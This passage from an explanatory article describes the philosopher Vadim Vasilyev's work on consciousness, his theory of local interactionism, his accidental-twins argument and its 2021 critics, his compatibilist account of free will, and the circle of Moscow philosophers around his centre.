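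Vasilyev's interest in the Chinese room also led to the discovery of a Soviet science-fiction story with much the same idea, "The Game" by Anatoly Dneprov. His old teacher Dobrokhotov mentioned the story when Vasilyev and Volkov were interviewing him, but couldn't remember who had written it. hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* describes how it came to philosophers' attention. Vasilyev's department also held a round table for the thought experiment's thirtieth anniversary, presumably in 2010. hardproblem.ru's *Roundtable "30th Anniversary of Searl's Chinese room"* (2018) lists Vasilyev, Volkov, Zotov and several students among the participants.

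### *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*

Vasilyev included an expanded version of the Coca-Cola argument in his 2009 book. According to the centre's summary of Vasilyev (2009), he takes the hard problem as the Australian philosopher David Chalmers formulated it in the late twentieth century, and examines how it relates to the mind-body problem and the problem of mental causation. The mind-body problem is how mental states are related to physical ones, for example whether a pain is a state of the brain. The problem of mental causation is whether the pain makes any difference to what we do. An answer to one of these questions may leave another open. For example, we might establish that pain makes people pull their hands out of fires and still not know why the brain produces pain at all. In a later article, "How can mind-body problem be solved?", summarised on hardproblem.ru, Vasilyev treats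 the mind-body problem as a set of narrower questions.

Much of the book critically examines other analytic philosophers, including Searle, Dennett and Chalmers. Vasilyev objects to Searle's view that a machine could behave just like us without having a mind. Dennett holds that once science has explained everything the brain does, no mystery about experience remains. Vasilyev told Reznik in 2021 that Dennett leads readers towards his theses more than he proves them. He meant this partly as praise, since he was describing the most original philosophers he had met, but it is also a criticism because Vasilyev values proof so highly.

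Vasilyev thinks that our experiences affect our behaviour, and this is where he disagrees with Chalmers, the main defender of the zombie argument. A philosophical zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that behaves exactly as the person does but feels nothing. Chalmers argues that if such a creature is possible, the physical facts alone do not account for consciousness. But a zombie would flinch and complain just as we do without feeling anything, which suggests that our experiences have no effect on our behaviour.

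He ends the book with his own solution, which he believes avoids the conceptual dead ends and preserves the common-sense belief that people's feelings and desires influence what they do. In 2011 David Dubrovsky, a philosopher at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy, published a thirteen-page article about the book in *Voprosy Filosofii*.

### The Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies

Volkov, the centre's other founder, wrote his Candidate's thesis on Dennett's theory of consciousness and has since worked mainly on free will and personal identity. Besides Volkov, hardproblem.ru lists four American philosophers on the centre's board of trustees: Derk Pereboom, Patricia Churchland, Paul Churchland and Jesse Prinz. Robert Howell, Vasilyev's co-director, has an honorary doctorate from the Faculty of Philosophy. The centre has taught a course on the mind and the brain at the university and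 runs a podcast for a general audience. Its website publishes articles, lectures and reviews. Vasilyev's contributions include a commentary on a survey of what Russian philosophers believe.

Its most unusual event was a 2014 conference on consciousness and free will, held on a cruise off Greenland. Volkov wrote an article about organising it. Chalmers and Paul Churchland led sessions, and one participant later wrote in a letter that most of those on board sided with Dennett.

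A group of younger philosophers has formed around the centre and Vasilyev's department. Anton Kuznetsov has written about Vasilyev's local interactionism as a new solution to the problem of mental causation. Besedin studies both George Berkeley and free will, combining history with theory much as Vasilyev does. In 2016, while still a student, Loginov defended the originality of the Chinese room in a conference paper. Philosophers often trace the idea to Leibniz, who imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Loginov replied that Leibniz had a quite different purpose, to support his theory that the world consists of mind-like substances.

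The centre credits Vasilyev with founding a school. There is good evidence for one, if a school is a group of people who work on the same problems in a similar way. For the tenth anniversary of his 2014 book, *Finikovyi kompot* asked twenty people whether they could conceive of a philosophical zombie, whether zombies were therefore possible, and what that would mean for materialism. Eleven of the twenty were from Moscow State University, and they ranged from established professors to students. Their answers appeared as Anokhin, Besedin, Bechin and colleagues (2024), *Zombies: Conceivability, Possibility, Hazard*.

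They do not share a doctrine. Konstantin Morozov, one of the contributors, finds zombies conceivable but does not think this makes them possible. He points out that people can imagine blue grass, and that before anyone knew about chlorophyll they could not see what was wrong with the idea. The idea of a zombie might contain a similar hidden contradiction. One reason he gives for suspecting this is that experience affects behaviour, and he cites work by Searle and Vasilyev in support. But he uses their work to defend a broad form of materialism, and he has argued elsewhere for panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature.

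Philosophers abroad have also taken up Vasilyev's ideas. In 2021 *Finikovyi kompot* published a discussion of the central argument of his 2014 book, with contributions from the prominent philosophers Dennett, McGinn, Eric Olson, Daniel Stoljar and Keith Frankish. Vasilyev's former student edits the journal, so the discussion is not independent evidence of his influence, though all five contributors thought the argument worth answering.

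## What is his own theory of mind and free will?

Vasilyev set out his own theory, which he calls local interactionism, in *Consciousness and Things* (2014). He holds that the brain produces private experiences, that these experiences make a difference to what people do, and that every physical event still has a sufficient physical cause. He had already proposed this view in English, as a possible answer to the hard problem, in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and Two Arguments for Interactionism* (2009). His 2017 book on free will builds on this theory.

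### Starting from natural beliefs

The subtitle of *Consciousness and Things* calls it a sketch of a "phenomenalistic ontology", which Beavitt translates as "phenomenological ontology". Ontology is the study of what exists and its general nature. Vasilyev asks how we have to think of things, causes and minds, given certain beliefs we cannot help having, rather than what they are like in themselves. These beliefs are that nothing happens without a cause, that the future will resemble the past, that things go on existing when nobody perceives them, and that other people have minds. Vasilyev accepts Hume's point that we cannot prove the first of these, and he sets aside whether it is true. He examines how the beliefs are connected and what follows from them.

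For example, anyone who expects the future to resemble the past already pictures the world as orderly. They also have a reason to prefer simple explanations, because predictions with fewer assumptions are generally more reliable. Vasilyev relies heavily on this principle of simplicity later in the book.

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, tried to describe exactly how things appear to us in consciousness. Vasilyev thinks such description cannot clarify unclear beliefs. He uses descriptions only as raw material for inferences, which he calls "phenomenological deductions". In his dialogue with Reznik, he said that free will and the relation of mind to body were marginal subjects for Husserl, whereas analytic philosophers discuss them constantly but rarely use phenomenological methods. He tries to combine the two approaches. He hopes for exact results because he is studying our own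 ways of thinking, which are not hidden from us as things in themselves might be.

That hope may be too optimistic, since which beliefs everybody shares is partly an empirical question. In the round table *Zombies* (Anokhin, Besedin and colleagues, 2024), Maxim Gorbachev cites studies with opposite results on whether ordinary people think experience has an aspect that can't be explained physically.

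Vasilyev nevertheless defends armchair philosophy and opposes the idea that philosophers should model their work on experimental science and become its assistants. In a 2019 paper on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it, he concluded that philosophers must choose between moving closer to the experimental disciplines and finding resources of their own. He told Reznik that philosophers need to rethink armchair methods, but that only armchair philosophy can keep the subject from dissolving into science. This concern explains why he wants armchair methods to work but doesn't show that they do.

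### The argument for local interactionism

Vasilyev's standard example of a conscious state is a mental image, such as an imagined orange. He avoids starting from beliefs and desires because he thinks other philosophers have shown that one could interpret these in purely physical or behavioural terms.

1. Mental states are private. Many people can see the same orange on a table, but only you have the orange you imagine.
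2. We believe that other people have such states too, although we never observe them. If these states did nothing, we would be assuming countless useless things, which the principle of simplicity forbids. So we must suppose that they affect behaviour.
3. Past events seem to shape present behaviour. Someone who nearly drowned as a child may refuse to get into a boat. But the accident is over and no longer exists, so something that exists now must stand in for it.
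4. A memory can stand in for it, because it reflects the accident and exists now, in the person whose behaviour we want to explain.
5. We also believe that physical events have physical causes. If the present state of the brain is not enough to explain the behaviour, some of the physical causes must lie outside the brain. Within the person, the memory makes the difference.

The fourth step has an obvious alternative. The accident changed the child's brain, and the change may still be there. If so, this physical trace could stand in for the past just as well as a private memory, and the memory may simply be the trace.

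Vasilyev argues against identifying mental states with brain states. If the Morning Star is the Evening Star, we can watch one continuously and see it take the other's place. If a pain is a brain state, we will observe only that the two always occur together, which we could expect even if they were different things. He concludes that the identity claim is meaningful but has no observable consequences of its own, and is therefore false. This argument is weak, because a claim we cannot test directly may still be true. Simplicity also seems to favour identity, since one thing is simpler than two that always occur together.

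### Two people with the same brain

He has a better-known argument that a brain trace alone does not determine what a person remembers. Some people call it the "causal trajectories argument", but he prefers "accidental twins argument". The fullest English version is in Vasilyev, Olson and colleagues (2021), *Discussion. Local Natural Supervenience and Causation*. The first premise is that identical events can have different causes. A billiard ball may move because another ball hits it or because the table falls over, and a brain could likewise reach its present state by different routes. The second premise is that people's memories tend to reflect their past. Vasilyev infers that two people with identical brains but different pasts could have different memories. He means that this is possible under the actual laws of nature, not merely imaginable.

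Suppose that at noon, by an enormous coincidence, Anna and Vera are physically identical down to the last particle, though they have lived different lives. Anna was once sick after drinking orange juice, while Vera spent happy summers picking oranges. If Vasilyev is right, Anna may still remember being sick and Vera may still remember the summers. When a waiter offers them orange juice or Coke, Anna takes the Coke and Vera takes the juice. Their memories explain why they chose differently, though nothing in their brains at noon does.

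If this could happen, mental states do not supervene locally on the brain, because experiences could differ between two identical brains. Vasilyev also uses the twins against epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces experiences but these have no effects. He imagines trillions of physical twins with different pasts. If experiences had no effects, all the twins would behave the same way whatever they felt or remembered, so their experiences would not match their behaviour. Our experiences do match our behaviour, and since our histories are no more natural than the twins', the match would be "something like a miracle" if epiphenomenalism were true. An epiphenomenalist can reply that physically identical people always have identical experiences, so there is no miracle to explain. The argument therefore works only if local supervenience is already false.

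### Does it fit with causal closure?

Vasilyev denies local supervenience but accepts global supervenience: a physical copy of the whole world would contain the same experiences. Otherwise, he argues, the same physical world could have had different pasts and could have different futures, and we cannot believe that while expecting the future to resemble the past. So Anna and Vera can differ mentally only if something physical also differs, though the difference need not be in their bodies. Their choices have sufficient physical causes, as causal closure requires, but some of those causes are outside their bodies.

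These claims are consistent. A genuine coin and a perfect forgery may be physically alike even though only one came from the mint, and a copy of the whole world would preserve this difference because it would include the mint. But the coins' different origins do not make them behave differently, whereas Anna and Vera act differently. A physical fact outside their bodies would have to affect what their hands do without first changing their brains. For example, Anna's sickness may have left a stain on a carpet in another city, but it is hard to see how the stain could influence her order. Vasilyev admits that it is not immediately clear which physical properties are relevant.

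Vasilyev wants to keep causal closure because experimental science depends on it. Yet Daniel Stoljar, one of his critics in the 2021 discussion, points out that neuroscience arguably also depends on local supervenience, which Vasilyev gives up. Neuroscientists look for the causes of behaviour in the nervous system and in what reaches it, not in the state of the whole world.

It is also unclear how much the memories contribute if the physical facts are sufficient. Beavitt explains that for Vasilyev mental states are causally relevant, but on a global scale they are conditions that must be present for the distant physical causes to take effect, rather than causes in their own right. Vasilyev denies that Anna's choice has two separate causes, each sufficient on its own, because the distant causes would not have worked without her memory. But the physical state of the world also guarantees that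 she has the memory. Vasilyev's interactionism is therefore weaker than the traditional kind, which held that the mind contributes something the physical facts do not determine.

### The 2021 objections

Eric Olson accepts both premises of the twins argument but denies that the conclusion follows. It may be possible that it will rain in Moscow tomorrow and possible that it will stay dry, but it cannot do both. Similarly, two people with different pasts might have identical brains, and different pasts might normally produce different memories, but it doesn't follow that people with identical brains could have different memories. Olson shows this by replacing "mental" with "physical" in the argument. Different pasts also tend to make people physically different, but nobody would infer that two physically identical people could be physically different. The argument would be valid if different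 pasts always had to produce different memories, but that is implausible.

Vasilyev replies that two possible situations can occur together unless one excludes the other, and that we have no reason to think either of these excludes the other. This shifts the burden of proof without meeting it, because anyone who accepts local supervenience thinks identical brains do exclude different memories.

Stoljar asks whether the people in the second premise, whose different pasts give them different memories, are physically identical. If they are, Vasilyev is assuming what he wants to prove. If they are not, the premise does not apply to people who are. Stoljar gives the example of a red sphere, a red pyramid and a blue pyramid. Things of the same colour can differ in shape, and things that differ in shape can differ in colour, but things of the same colour cannot differ in colour. Vasilyev answers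 that he leaves open in the premise whether the people are identical, and claims that they are only in the conclusion. He therefore does not assume his conclusion, but he still has not shown how it follows from the premises.

Colin McGinn says that memories reflect the past only because the brain does. Someone might seem to remember playing tennis yesterday because he did, because he played the day before, because he dreamt it, or because somebody drugged him. The memory could be the same in each case, presumably because the brain state is the same. McGinn cannot believe that a memory of a tennis game and a memory of a dinner party could have the same neural basis. Vasilyev agrees that memories can be false but says he needs only the possibility that they reflect the past. He thinks anyone who insists that the same memory requires the same brain state is assuming local supervenience. That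 is true, but McGinn shows that the facts about memory are compatible with local supervenience, which is all he has to show.

Keith Frankish imagines a tiny camera beside the eye that stores snapshots on a drive in the skull and projects them onto the retina on request. Two such devices could reach the same state by different routes, and each would normally reflect its owner's past. Both of Vasilyev's premises therefore hold, but devices in the same physical state must contain the same pictures. Vasilyev concedes that his argument fails for purely physical systems. He thinks it should still work for human memory as long as we do not know that our memories are physical.

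His paper defends this position with an analogy. Every morning a plump man enters a building and a slim man comes out, and in the evening they change places. We reasonably conclude, rather than assume, that they are two men, though it could be one man in disguise. But here we have seen a difference between the men. Nobody has ever observed two identical brains with different memories, so Vasilyev has no comparable evidence. Frankish can cite the memory loss that follows brain damage and a growing body of research on how the brain stores memories.

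Daniel Dennett attacks the first-person starting point. In his story "Where Am I?", his brain sits in a vat while a computer runs as an exact backup, and he cannot tell which of them is controlling his body. He takes this to show that we know less about our own minds from the inside than we suppose. Vasilyev does not see the parallel with his twins, but he suggests a variation. If one of your eyes and one of your ears were connected to one remote body, and the others to a second body, you could meet yourself in the street. He allows that this might cast doubt on the privacy of experience, which is the first step of his own argument, and so help those who identify mind and brain, though not enough to change his view.

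Olson and Stoljar seem right that the premises do not establish the conclusion. Vasilyev makes a stronger point when he complains that nearly all philosophers accept local supervenience but seldom explain why.

Russian critics have raised similar doubts. Volkov argued in 2015 that the mind supervenes on the brain both locally and globally. Vasilyev says Frankish's camera reminds him of an earlier objection by Volkov. Anton Kuznetsov, who is more sympathetic, thinks the hardest task is defining "local" and "non-local" events so that the distinction is not merely relative. Alexey Safronov wrote in 2021 that Vasilyev set out to overcome the one-sidedness of both analytic philosophy and phenomenology but ended up on the analytic side.

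### Zombies

Vasilyev also contributed to the 2024 round table on zombies (Anokhin and colleagues). Another contributor, Ermogen Grill, cites *Consciousness and Things* for Vasilyev's rejection of the zombie argument. Grill thinks people who trust common sense about consciousness should reject the argument too, because it leads to epiphenomenalism.

This is probably compatible with the 2021 paper, in which Vasilyev agrees with Chalmers that we can clearly conceive of a brain state without the experience that goes with it. A zombie must lack experience and still behave exactly as we do. If Anna's memory helps to explain why she orders Coke, a physical copy of her with no memories might order something else, and then it would not be a zombie. Ivan Devyatko makes the same general point in the round table. If wanting coffee helps to send him to the kitchen, a creature without that wish would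 not behave as he does.

### Free will

Vasilyev's *In Defence of Classical Compatibilism* (2017) applies this theory to free will. Classical compatibilists define free will as the ability to act as one wants. A prisoner who wants to leave and cannot is not free to leave, but someone who stays at home because she wants to is acting freely, even if earlier events caused that desire. Free will in this sense is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

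Vasilyev told Reznik that a person with this freedom is morally responsible if they also choose rationally and have moral norms. A toddler who takes a toy from a shop is doing what he wants, but he has not weighed the alternatives or learned that stealing is wrong. An adult thief has usually done both. In his introduction to Vasilyev and colleagues, Loginov counts rational choice as part of free will itself. That would mean the toddler lacks free will, whereas in the account Vasilyev gave Reznik, the toddler has free will but is not responsible.

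These conditions place no restriction on where the desires come from. If a hypnotist implanted the thief's desire to steal, the thief might still act on it, choose rationally and know that stealing is wrong. Many philosophers would hesitate to blame him, and critics of compatibilism often use such cases.

Vasilyev calls his position ultracompatibilism because he thinks free will is compatible with causal closure as well as with determinism. Closure poses a separate threat because, if physical causes are always sufficient, our desires may seem to have no effect, and then nobody really acts because of what they want. He replies that desires, like memories, are conditions that must be present for the physical causes to take effect. This defence depends on local interactionism being true.

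Vasilyev also partly agrees with libertarians, who hold that we are free only if nothing predetermines our acts. Like them, he thinks the state of a person's body at one moment does not settle what that person will do next. Anna and Vera, for example, could have identical bodies at noon and then choose different drinks. But most libertarians think that, to be free, Anna must also have been able to choose a different drink even if the entire past had been the same. Vasilyev's view rules this out, because he thinks the physical state of the whole world does settle what she will do.

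### On the edge of analytic philosophy

Vasilyev told Reznik that the average analytic philosopher also rejects classical compatibilism and has little to do with phenomenology. These are two more reasons he places himself at the periphery of the movement.

Beavitt, who works in Yekaterinburg at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy and Law, considers *Consciousness and Things* a promising start and thinks local interactionism could be relevant well beyond the philosophy of mind. But he finds it hard to distinguish Vasilyev's deductions from Husserl's method of discovering essences, and he thinks Vasilyev sometimes dismisses continental philosophy too easily. He also wanted more on how one private consciousness interacts with another, since Vasilyev discusses only how the mental and the physical interact.

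Beavitt is less impressed by the 2021 critics and thinks that Dennett missed the point entirely. In Beavitt's view, the essence of Vasilyev's position is that it is "potentially more useful" than its rivals, not that it is truer. Vasilyev would probably not be satisfied with that defence, since he told Reznik that he regards free will and consciousness as theoretical puzzles and hopes to find their exact solutions.
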